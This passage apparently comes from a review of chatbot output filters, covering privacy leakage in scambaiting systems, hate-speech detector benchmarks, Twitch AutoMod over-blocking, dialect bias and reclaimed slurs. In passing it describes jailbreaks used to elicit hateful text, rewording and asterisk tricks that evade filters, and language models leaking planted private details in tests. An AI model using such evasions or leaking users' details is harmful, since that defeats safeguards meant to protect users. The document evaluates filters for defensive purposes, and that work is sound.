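The leakage figure is an average of risk scores assigned by a model, not a count of leaks. An average of 0.0085 could mean that about one reply in 106 reveals a bank account number and scores 0.9, while the rest reveal nothing and score 0. If such leaks were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have a 9% chance of containing at least one. The same average could come from tiny scores on harmless replies.

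The engagement score depends on a reply's length, the variety of its words and whether it contains a question mark. No scammer read the replies, because the system wrote them for existing conversations, so the score cannot show whether a scammer would have kept talking.

Three people also rated replies in 100 conversations. They judged as safe 96% of the replies written by a fine-tuned version of the guard model MD-Judge and 92% of those written by a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3. The safety ratings covered more than privacy, so these figures don't show how often replies leaked private information either.

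Hossain and colleagues conclude that stricter moderation settings leak less but limit the conversation. Their evidence is a comparison of four fine-tuned guard models.

| Model | Turns within the safety limit | Engagement score | Personal-information risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| MD-Judge | 9 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

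The conclusion is plausible, since the models with lower risk scores did have shorter conversations. But the comparison is between different models rather than one model at stricter and looser settings, and the conversations differ by only two turns. Two of the average risk scores are also above 0.4, the cut-off at which replies should have been removed. MD-Judge's score of 0.57 is roughly a hundred times the risk reported in the simulation, which started from the same model, and the paper does not explain the difference.

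A more direct test is to plant known private details in the prompt and count how many reappear. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, did this with six language models and 11 types of detail, under a policy against repeating them. The models leaked the details in 52.3% of tests on average when asked for them directly, and in 86.3% when also told to reason step by step. A filter must therefore screen any reasoning the user can see as well as the final answer.

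The team tried four detectors on the output: pattern matching, a word-frequency classifier, a version of GLiNER and a language model used as a judge. None was consistently the best. Searching the output for planted details misses paraphrases, but it can distinguish the victim's real account number from an invented one, which a general detector cannot do.

### When people approve the replies

Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system that emailed real scammers for five months to get them to reveal the bank accounts they use, so that banks could act. ChatGPT suggested each reply, and a person reviewed it before it was sent. Reviewers did not edit the suggestions for the first 120 days, but could edit them for the last 34.

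In the second period, reviewers sent 1,905 of 2,760 suggestions (69%) unchanged. The paper later says that fewer than half went out unchanged, and its breakdown of edits by size implies 42%. The median edit was zero characters, which supports the higher figure.

This acceptance rate is little help in judging privacy, because reviewers may have edited replies for sounding wrong rather than for revealing private information. Siadati and colleagues report no leak rate. Their system also wrote as ten invented people, so it had no real victim's details to reveal. Using an invented persona removes much of the risk that Hossain and colleagues try to filter out, but this isn't possible when the scammer is already talking to a real user.

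The study measured engagement with actual scammers. Of 2,638 people contacted, 48.7% replied and 466 (17.7%) revealed an account. That share was nearly the same with editing (17.3%) as without (17.8%), so the edits did not clearly help. Human review was practical partly because the conversations were slow. Scammers took a median of 3.3 hours to answer, whereas chatbot users expect a reply within seconds.

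### Discarding drafts until one is safe

When new drafts are very easy to generate, even a very crude privacy filter can be worthwhile. Suppose a scambaiting system must send 10,000 replies, and one draft in 500 contains the victim's real account number. Without a filter, about 20 replies would leak it. A filter with 95% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would discard about a fifth of all drafts, and nearly all the discarded drafts would be harmless.

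If the system writes a new draft each time, it needs about 2,520 extra drafts to send its 10,000 replies, and only 1.25 of those replies leak the number. That is about 135 extra drafts for each leak prevented. At a tenth of a cent per draft, preventing a leak costs about 13 cents, far less than the harm from giving a scammer a working account number.

The calculation assumes that every new draft has the same small chance of a leak. But if the scammer has just asked for an account number, a leak is more likely in every draft. The system therefore still needs a limit on retries, and here it sends a stalling line, such as a complaint about slow internet, when it reaches that limit.

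Retrying often fails when the user needs the flagged detail. Suppose a hotel guest asks a chatbot for the phone number on their own booking, and nine drafts in ten include it. The same filter passes 5% of the drafts with the number and 80% of those without it, so 4.5% of all drafts pass with the number and 8% pass without it. If the system retries until a draft passes, it writes eight drafts on average, and 64% of guests who ask get an answer without their number, compared with 10% if there were no filter.

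If the guest has logged in, the software can compare the flagged number with the guest's own booking and let the number through if they match. This is better than lowering the filter's recall, which would also help the guest but would let through more of other people's numbers.

Some detectors instead try to judge whether a detail is relevant to the user's question. *PII-Bench* (2026) found that language models were adequate at finding personal details but much worse at deciding which ones a question required. In *CAPID* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its accuracy at judging relevance from 51% to 93%. But users aren't entitled to a detail just because it is relevant. If the guest asks who is staying in the next room, answering requires that person's name, but the chatbot should still withhold it.

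## Detectors tested on machine-written hate: HateBench and SoftHateBench

Most of the abuse classifiers described so far were trained on posts written by people, but an output filter screens text from a language model. It is unclear whether the training carries over, since chatbots rarely write like angry forum users.

### Eight detectors on six generators

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight existing detectors on text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four smaller open models. They asked each model for good, bad or neutral statements about 34 identity groups, such as Muslims, women and immigrants. They made each request plainly and inside two jailbreaks, prompts meant to override a model's safety training. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 11,016 texts, and a third settled disagreements. After removing refusals, they had 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 acceptable ones.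 Agreement between labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.846, twice the figure for ToxiChat.

Several of the eight detectors are encoders similar to HateBERT and fine-tuned on human-written posts, but HateBERT itself is not among them. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of texts were hateful |
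|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 89% | 81% | 8% | 16% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81% | 90% | 19% | 9% |
| LFTW | 79% | 85% | 19% | 8% |
| Perspective API | 77% | 87% | 22% | 7% |
| Detoxify (original) | 72% | 86% | 28% | 6% |
| HSBERT | 72% | 90% | 31% | 6% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 70% | 81% | 30% | 5% |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 69% | 76% | 29% | 5% |

So the detectors' training carries over to machine-written text, at least for blunt statements about a named group. Moderation catches about 320 more hateful texts than TweetHate, an encoder trained on 13 collections of tweets, but raises about 424 more false alarms. On this test set, Moderation is the better filter if a miss is more than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% of texts were hateful, a miss would have to be about 56 times as bad for Moderation to be the better filter.

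The false-positive rates are probably higher than an operator would see in practice, because every acceptable text here answers a request about an identity group and many contain swearing. Recall would be lower against someone trying to get past the filter, because Shen and colleagues found that deliberate rewording usually defeats these detectors.

### Why GPT-4's text looked harder

For individual generators, Shen and colleagues report only macro F1. The table shows these scores for the four best detectors, and the last column shows their scores on human comments from Measuring Hate Speech.

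| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | Baichuan2 | Dolly2 | OPT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | .840 | .824 | .949 | .917 | .787 | .731 | .742 |
| Moderation | .905 | .658 | .909 | .899 | .852 | .726 | .632 |
| LFTW | .844 | .710 | .892 | .895 | .784 | .687 | .660 |
| Perspective | .878 | .621 | .885 | .855 | .809 | .715 | .679 |

Perspective scored lower on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's because it wrongly flagged more of the acceptable ones. It correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's acceptable texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Combined with the macro F1 scores and the class sizes, these rates imply a recall of about 94% on GPT-3.5 and 98% on GPT-4. This differs from the explanation given by Shen and colleagues, who conclude that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models and probably cannot identify their hate speech.

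The likely reason is profanity, which appears in 53% of GPT-4's acceptable texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Both jailbreaks told the model to swear constantly, and GPT-4 often seems to have done so without writing anything hateful. The 54% false-positive rate therefore probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that doesn't swear. Detectors can also avoid the problem, since TweetHate's score hardly changed.

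Detectors also have trouble with the names of groups. To see which words mattered, Shen and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the detector's score. "Gay" had the most influence on all three detectors they report, ahead of insults such as "inferior". Perspective's F1 was .667 on texts about gay people, compared with .933 on texts about Christians.

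All four detectors did better on text from most of the generators than on human comments. But the models were asked to say something toxic about a named group, whereas the comments came from real online discussions, and different people labelled the two sets. The result therefore doesn't show that machine-written hate is inherently easier to detect. A fair comparison would need people and models to write about the same things in the same setting.

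### The same filter behind a safer generator

A team in Potsdam repeated the study in 2026 with the same six generators and three newer ones. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reports the following counts from 16,524 texts, 1,836 per generator.

| Generator | Hateful in 2025 study | Hateful in 2026 | Acceptable in 2026 | Refusals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
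| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 761 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 852 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 971 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 1,070 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | – | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-Instruct | – | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

A filter with Moderation's recall and false-positive rate from the first study, screening Mistral-Instruct's output, would flag about 1,123 hateful texts and 107 acceptable ones, a precision of 91%. Even if it never flagged a refusal, the same filter would flag about 59 acceptable texts from GPT-5-nano and no hateful ones, so its precision would be zero.

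Although none of GPT-5-nano's 1,836 texts was found hateful, its true rate of hateful texts could be as high as about three in 1,836 if the texts were independent. At that rate, the filter would catch two or three hateful texts and raise 59 false alarms, a precision of about 4%. It would be worth running only if a miss were at least 22 times as bad as a false alarm, even though half the requests in this set ask for something nasty. An operator who moves to a safer generator should therefore measure the filter again and probably raise its threshold.

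The zeros depend on the prompts, however. GPT-4 wrote hateful text in the first study but none in the second, because both jailbreaks had stopped working on it. Only one still worked on GPT-3.5. A new jailbreak could quickly raise the base rate again, so the operator needs to keep sampling the traffic.

The replication team also writes that detectors still do worse on newer models such as GPT-5. Its data can't show this for recall, because GPT-5-nano produced no hateful text to detect. For the same reason, a single false alarm would give a detector an F1 score of zero for the hateful class.

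### When a language model supplies the labels

The team could not label 16,524 texts by hand, so it had GPT-5-mini label them using a written definition of hate speech with examples. The zeros above are fairly reliable, because people agreed with GPT-5-mini on all 100 texts they checked from GPT-5-nano and all 100 from GPT-OSS. The labels for other generators are less reliable. For OPT, people disagreed with 36 of 100 labels.

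On the original HateBench texts, GPT-5-mini had a recall of .918 and a precision of .817 against the human labels. It labelled 748 acceptable texts as hateful, 270 hateful texts as acceptable, and another 29 hateful texts as refusals. It labelled 4,090 texts hateful, 12% more than people did. Its accuracy was .866, the same as that of TweetHate in the first study, which was the best of the detectors GPT-5-mini would be used to grade.

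In the first study, Moderation flagged about 3,262 hateful texts and 780 acceptable ones, for a precision of .81 and a recall of .90. If GPT-5-mini's labels replaced the human ones, the effect on a detector's score would depend on whether the detector and GPT-5-mini make the same mistakes.

- If its errors were unrelated to Moderation's, it would confirm 91.8% of the correct flags and 17.8% of the false alarms, 3,134 in total. Moderation's measured precision would fall to .78 (3,134/4,042) and its recall to .77 (3,134/4,090).
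- If the two made the same false alarms as far as possible, 748 of Moderation's 780 would count as correct. Precision would rise to .93 and recall to .92.

In both cases the detector is exactly as good as before.

The replication's scores may reflect some of this. From the human-labelled set to the new one, precision rose for all eight detectors with reported scores on both, and recall fell for seven. HSBERT's precision rose from .71 to .87, and its recall fell from .91 to .73. A labelling model that calls too many texts hateful would have this effect, because some false alarms would count as correct flags and some correctly passed texts as misses. A change in the base rate can't be the reason, since both sets are about 46% hateful. But the new set has different generators, and the team chose each detector's threshold for the best F1, so the labels may not fully explain the change.

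OpenAI's omni-Moderation was the only detector whose recall rose. On the human labels, its F1 for the hateful class was .838, just behind TweetHate's .844. On GPT-5-mini's labels, it was .891, well ahead of every other detector. The team suspects that it helped that OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini. Scoring the detectors on the 900 new texts that people labelled would be a good check.

A labelling model with these error rates would be much less useful on ordinary traffic. If 2% of replies were hateful, it would label about 19% hateful, and only one in ten of those labels would be right. The operator can correct the overall share if people have measured the labelling model's recall a and false-positive rate c on similar text:

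true share = (labelled share − c) / (a − c).

For HateBench this gives (0.522 − 0.178) / (0.918 − 0.178), or 46%, which matches the human labels. But the formula doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and when hate is rare, a small error in c makes the estimate useless.

Zhang and colleagues labelled the PersonaHate dataset by a vote of six models, including OpenAI's Moderation and Llama Guard 3. On human-written posts from HateXplain, the individual models had recalls of 76% to 98% but precisions of only 61% to 73%. Requiring four votes gave a recall of 92% and a precision of 74%, while requiring five lowered recall to 79% and raised precision to 82%. The team chose four because it gave the best F1.

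Three people then checked 400 of the dataset's own texts, and their majority agreed with the models on 87%. Where all three people agreed, the models matched them on 276 of 281 texts. That leaves about 72 matches with the majority on the 119 texts where the people disagreed, or 61%. Model labels are therefore good enough for the obvious cases, but people still need to decide the disputed ones.

### Hostile arguments in polite language

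HateBench's requests mostly produced open hostility. *SoftHateBench* tests detectors on arguments that lead the reader to a hostile conclusion without insults or threats. It used DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn each of 16,426 hateful posts into a polite argument that combines a widely shared value with a claim about the targeted group. Ranking and human review narrowed these to 4,745 arguments. Each was then rewritten in two vaguer versions, one that refers to the group indirectly and one that reads like a cautious social-media post.

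The table gives the percentage of texts each model flagged. The last row gives the share of a sample that at least two of three annotators judged to be valid soft hate.

| Model | Explicit posts | Polite argument | Group named indirectly | Cautious post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (IMSyPP) | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
| HateBERT (GroNLP) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
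| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Judged valid by people | – | 85 | 76 | 64 |

The second HateBERT row probably doesn't measure how well HateBERT detects hate speech. The developers used public checkpoints without further fine-tuning, so they may have loaded the base model, which has no trained output layer. A score of exactly zero on all three softer sets would fit this explanation, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

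The first row is uncertain too. For that model, the developers cite a study of annotator disagreement rather than the HateBERT paper, so it may not be built on HateBERT. Shen and colleagues excluded a detector from the same study because its categories, which include "inappropriate" and "violent", did not match their definition of hate.

How the developers chose the texts partly explains the size of the drop. They kept an explicit post only if more than seven of 11 detectors flagged it, and the 11 included HateBERT (IMSyPP), HateRoBERTa and Qwen3Guard. They also used two other encoders to screen out polite versions that looked openly hateful, so the polite versions that remained had already got past similar encoders.

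The scores also measure only recall, since these sets contain no acceptable texts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100. Gemma 3's 97.4 could reflect accurate detection or a tendency to flag too much, and so could Qwen3Guard's odd rise to 70.8 when the texts no longer named the group.

A smaller test that included acceptable arguments gives a rough idea of how often three large models raise false alarms. GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 72.6% and a macro F1 of 71.1%. If the test had equal numbers of hateful and acceptable texts, these figures are consistent with a recall of 50%, the same as on the cautious posts, and a false-positive rate of about 5%. The same calculation gives false-positive rates below 1% for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. These models seem to miss soft hate because they flag very little of this kind of text, so a more sensitive prompt might help. However, the acceptable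 arguments favoured the groups concerned, which makes them easier to recognise as acceptable than a neutral report or a dispute over policy.

It isn't obvious that a filter should catch all of these texts. In one example, the original post is about burning a woman's headscarf. The polite version says that public institutions often ban clothing seen as promoting a religious ideology, and that schools and governments in secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. Those sentences could appear in a news report. An operator who blocks them will also block some ordinary political discussion.

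SoftHateBench attributes models' failures to not working out the unstated step in the argument. When that step was added to the prompt, Qwen3-4B's recall on the cautious posts rose from 23% to 92%. But the added step is often the hostile claim itself, for example that a group harms the community, so the gain is weaker evidence than it looks. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help, as GPT-OSS-20B does this and still flagged fewer texts than the much smaller Gemma 3.

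### Training small detectors on machine-written text

Developers can train a filter on machine-written text if it will be used to screen such text. Zhang and colleagues had eight language models write short monologues for 2,285 invented characters, each giving a favourable or unfavourable view of one of HateBench's 34 groups. The models produced 791,283 usable texts, and the researchers drew a balanced training set of 67,452 from them. BERT trained on this set had an F1 of 86.9 on HateBench, close to Claude Opus 4.6 at 89.0. BERT had trailed Claude by 17 points on the human posts in HateXplain.

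The same pattern appears when detectors already trained on human-written posts are trained further on the new set. The table gives F1 in percent, and the figure for human-written posts is the average over HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech.

| Detector | HateBench, before | HateBench, after | Human posts, before | Human posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
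| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 | 87.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 87.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 |

The average gain is 8.3 points on machine-written text and about half a point on human posts. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the average over all four collections, which hides this difference. The larger gain is the relevant one for an output filter, but HateBench favours these detectors because it covers the same groups and also consists of direct statements about them.

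Variety in the training text mattered as well as quantity. Trained on 10,000 examples about five groups, the encoder DeBERTa-v3 averaged 72.4 over the four collections when one model had written all the examples and 76.4 when eight had. A developer who trains a filter only on the output of the chatbot it will screen may therefore get a weaker filter that needs retraining when the chatbot changes.

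Adding a few training examples can help detectors with new subjects. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled examples about six recent topics, including vaccines, masks and the war in Ukraine, and trained three detectors on them. On a separate benchmark for these topics, Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 rose from 61.1 to 72.7 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.0 to 76.7. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.8 with only a prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 3% of the hate about masks, so an operator can't assume a large model will recognise a new kind of abuse without being shown examples.

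## What over-blocking removes: Twitch AutoMod and reclaimed slurs

The HateBench detectors reacted more strongly to the word "gay" than to insults such as "inferior". A filter that relies on words like this will miss politely worded abuse and block harmless text about the people such abuse targets. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod screens viewers' live chat messages rather than a language model's output, but it also has to determine whether text is abusive. Streamers choose how strict it is, and it holds flagged messages in a queue where a moderator can approve them.

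### The AutoMod audit

The team set up streams that no other users could see and connected three bots. One posted the messages, a second recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices about the messages it had held. Some messages neither appeared in the chat nor triggered a notice. Most of these contained slurs, and the team suspects that a site-wide filter removed them before AutoMod ran.

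The bots sent more than 107,000 messages from four labelled datasets, with AutoMod's filters for discrimination at their highest setting. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published share of acceptable messages that got through.

| Dataset | Where the texts come from | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | People trying to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
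| ToxiGen | GPT-3, mostly implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod did no better than a filter that flags 41% of messages at random. DynaHate is an unusually hard test, but the result on SBIC is poor too, because the team counted a post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive.

Both kinds of error come from AutoMod's reliance on offensive words. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity, while about 73% of the acceptable DynaHate messages it blocked contained some. The team then took 110 offensive messages that had got through and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur, and AutoMod blocked them all. Hiding part of an offensive word behind asterisks cut the share of messages blocked from 100% to 4%.

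Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them as empowering or affectionate. To test whether AutoMod allows such uses, the team picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in harmless, educational or empowering statements, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at the "Some" setting and 98.5% at "Maximum". The rate in ordinary chat must be far lower, since the team chose the phrases for being sensitive. Some streamers would also want a moderator to check one of the other statements, which praises "strong independent bitches".

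Raising AutoMod's strictness from "Some" to "Maximum" increased recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 6.31% to 6.42%, while the share of harmless statements blocked rose by nine percentage points. A lower setting would block fewer harmless messages, but AutoMod would still miss nearly all the implicit hate. It apparently scores little of this hate higher than acceptable text, so no threshold would catch most of it without also blocking much acceptable text.

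### How a group's name comes to signal abuse

A classifier can learn to treat a harmless word as a warning sign simply because the word is common in abusive training examples. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this in a classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. They work at Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, and had trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share applies to the training data, Bayes' rule gives

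P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 · 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

A comment with the word was therefore about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. If a classifier scored "I am a gay man" using only that word, a score of 0.58 would be justified. That score would be well calibrated for comments containing the word, so checking calibration on similar data would not reveal the problem.

Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. AUC rose from .952 to .960 on 77,000 test sentences built from templates, such as "I hate all ⟨group⟩", and barely changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered the template AUC to .946. The remedy takes little work, but it only helps with terms that the developer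 thinks to include.

Annotators can introduce bias as well. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, could offend anyone. Workers given no further information answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have answered "no" only to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the result suggests that many of the original "yes" answers came from misreading the dialect.

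*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black text were closer to the ratings of annotators who held more racist beliefs than to those of other annotators.

### African American English, from 2019 to now

Two studies from 2019 showed how classifiers acquire these biases. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained simple classifiers on five collections of tweets, then tested them on tweets by people whose word choice resembled that of residents of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. One classifier marked 17.3% of the first group's tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second group's.

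The training tweets for that classifier came from a search for terms from a hate-speech lexicon. One reclaimed spelling of the n-word was 15 times as common in the first group's tweets as in the second's, so a search that includes it will bring in a lot of ordinary conversation. The classifier may then learn to treat other features of the dialect as offensive too. But Davidson and colleagues compared the groups on unlabelled tweets, so the difference in flags doesn't directly measure false alarms.

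Sap and colleagues did have labels for their comparison. They trained a classifier on the same collection and measured its errors on tweets it had not trained on.

| Tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| All | 91.4% | 17.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English even though its false-positive rate there was five times as high. Annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would agree with most of the labels. The true false-positive rate may be even higher, because annotators probably misread some of the tweets counted as correctly flagged.

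These were basic classifiers, but newer systems have similar problems. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the encoder toxic-bert gave African American English toxicity scores that averaged 1.8 times those for standard American English. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five missed implicit hate and blocked too many reclaimed slurs and replies arguing against hate.

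The bias can also affect a chatbot before any filter screens its output. Developers often train chatbots with reward models, which score drafts by how much people would probably like them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English and predicted people's preferences about it less accurately.

### Reclaimed slurs and disagreement within a group

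A reclaimed slur is an insult that its targets have adopted for their own use, as activists did with "queer" in the late 20th century. Members of the targeted group often disagree about which uses are acceptable. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs and had 21 people from the targeted communities label them. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 for a slur against women, 0.15 for one against gay people and 0.06, barely above chance, for the n-word. The annotators were recruited through networks for AI researchers, so they probably had more in common with each other than members of the communities do as a whole.

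*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four guard or moderation models and four general-purpose models on the same posts. None reliably agreed with the annotators, and all did worst on words reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hateful use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Most of the models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. But the annotators disagreed so much among themselves that no model could agree closely with them. An operator could let each user decide what to block.

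### Letting users see what a filter withheld

For *Recourse for Reclamation* (2024), Chien, McKee and colleagues built a chatbot filter that offers this choice. It drops common words such as "the" from a reply, splits the rest into phrases of two and three words, and sends each phrase to Perspective for a score. The filter uses the highest score to decide what to do with the reply.

- Below 0.35, the user sees the reply.
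- From 0.35 up to 0.7, the software names the two worst phrases and the likely kinds of harm, and asks whether the user wants to see the reply. A user who looks at it can then allow such phrases, keep filtering them or decide later.
- At 0.7 or above, the chatbot says "I don't know" and the user gets no choice.

Scoring phrases lets users see what triggered the filter, but it removes context that could show a phrase to be harmless. Longer replies are also more likely to trigger a false alarm because they contain more phrases. A reply with n words left after the first step has 2n − 3 phrases. If each harmless phrase had a 1% chance of scoring above 0.35, independently of the others, the filter would stop 16% of harmless replies with 10 remaining words and 86% of those with 100. Real phrases overlap, so the increase would be less steep. In the pilot, the filter flagged a list of feminist books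 and a factual statement about the mental health of bisexual people.

Thirty volunteers at Google DeepMind talked to a chatbot about identity, once with this filter and once with a fixed threshold of 0.35. Chien and colleagues analysed the results for 27 of them. With the filter, the number of "I don't know" replies per conversation fell from 4.8 to 2.4, and the average usability score rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100, with a 95% interval for the gain of 2.6 to 13.8. But participants felt less able to modify the chatbot's replies, perhaps because the choice led them to expect more control than they got.

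Participants chose to see the withheld reply every time the software offered it. Chien and colleagues report that participants asked to adjust the filter 68.3% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper quotes the question as "should we filter responses like this in the future?", and a "yes" would mean keeping the filter. The volunteers were also interested in responsible AI, and may have been more curious about blocked replies than most users.

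The upper limit has a more serious weakness, because it relies on the same biased scores. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an equivalent in African American English, a score of 95%. At that score, the user could never choose to allow the phrase. Chien and colleagues suggest that a strict upper limit could deal with legal risks, but Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not whether it is illegal.

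Perspective will run until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and will not help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who rebuilds the filter with a different classifier will have to choose new thresholds. The meaning of a score also changed between versions of Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how a later version moved about 10,000 prompts in a standard test set from toxic to non-toxic.

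### Whether over-blocking is the lesser harm

Many operators would accept this over-blocking for the sake of safety, which is reasonable for a homework helper used by ten-year-olds. The children lose little if it never writes a slur, even a reclaimed one, and they can't be expected to set their own thresholds. A company's public chatbot also has little reason to use such words, since it isn't a member of any group that reclaimed them. The case for letting people use their own language therefore applies mainly when the software edits, translates or quotes what someone wrote.

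Missed abuse can silence people too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking online abuse to poorer mental health, violence and the withdrawal of marginalised people from public discussion. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an independent assessment that found Facebook had done too little before 2018 to stop people using it to incite violence in Myanmar, a much greater harm than a withheld chatbot reply.

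But a stricter filter has to catch more abuse to justify its false alarms, and AutoMod's highest setting caught hardly any more of the implicit hate. That setting may not protect children from grooming either. Sabadin and colleagues note that groomers rely heavily on praise, small talk and requests for secrecy, which contain nothing a word list could catch.

The losses also fall largely on the people the filter is supposed to protect. A gay teenager who asks a chatbot about coming out is more likely to get no answer than a teenager who asks about football. In the Google DeepMind pilot, one participant got "I don't know" so often on race and LGBT rights that they mostly discussed class instead.

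Operators can underestimate this loss. A user who receives a slur can report it, but someone who gets "I don't know" may not realise that a filter withheld an answer. Complaints will therefore tend to push operators towards stricter filters, even where false alarms do more harm. I think a strict default is right for young children, but a general assistant for adults should at least tell them when it has withheld a reply, and let them see the milder ones.

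### What an average false-positive rate hides

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 acceptable replies, 500 of which mention gay people. The table shows a hypothetical filter before and after an update.

| Acceptable replies | Number | Blocked before | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 500 | 150 (30%) | 200 (40%) |
| All others | 9,500 | 285 (3%) | 95 (1%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 435 (4.4%) | 295 (3.0%) |

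The update cuts the average false-positive rate by about a third, but the filter now blocks 40% of acceptable replies that mention gay people, up from 30%. Even before the update, a reader who saw only the 4.4% average could not have known that the rate for these replies was so much higher.

A small random sample would not measure the problem well. Among 300 acceptable replies, only about 15 would mention gay people. If the filter had blocked five of those, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate on such replies would run from about 12% to 62%. The operator should sample replies about each group, and replies in each dialect, separately.

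The right remedy depends on why the false-positive rates differ between groups. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that ranked texts well within each of three groups but gave one group consistently higher scores. Its AUC was .93 within each group but only .79 when all the texts were pooled. In such a case, more balanced training data or a separate threshold for that group could even out the false-positive rates. If the classifier can't tell abuse from ordinary speech within the group, as AutoMod often couldn't, a higher threshold for that group would mostly replace false positives with missed abuse. Sabadin and colleagues warn that this leaves the same people less protected, so the operator needs to measure both recall and the false-positive rate for each group.

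## Guard models on medical, financial and legal questions

As with reclaimed slurs, alarming words in medicine, finance and law are often harmless. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask what dose of a sedative stops someone breathing, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of the subject. Guard models are attractive here because operators can use them without first labelling training examples.

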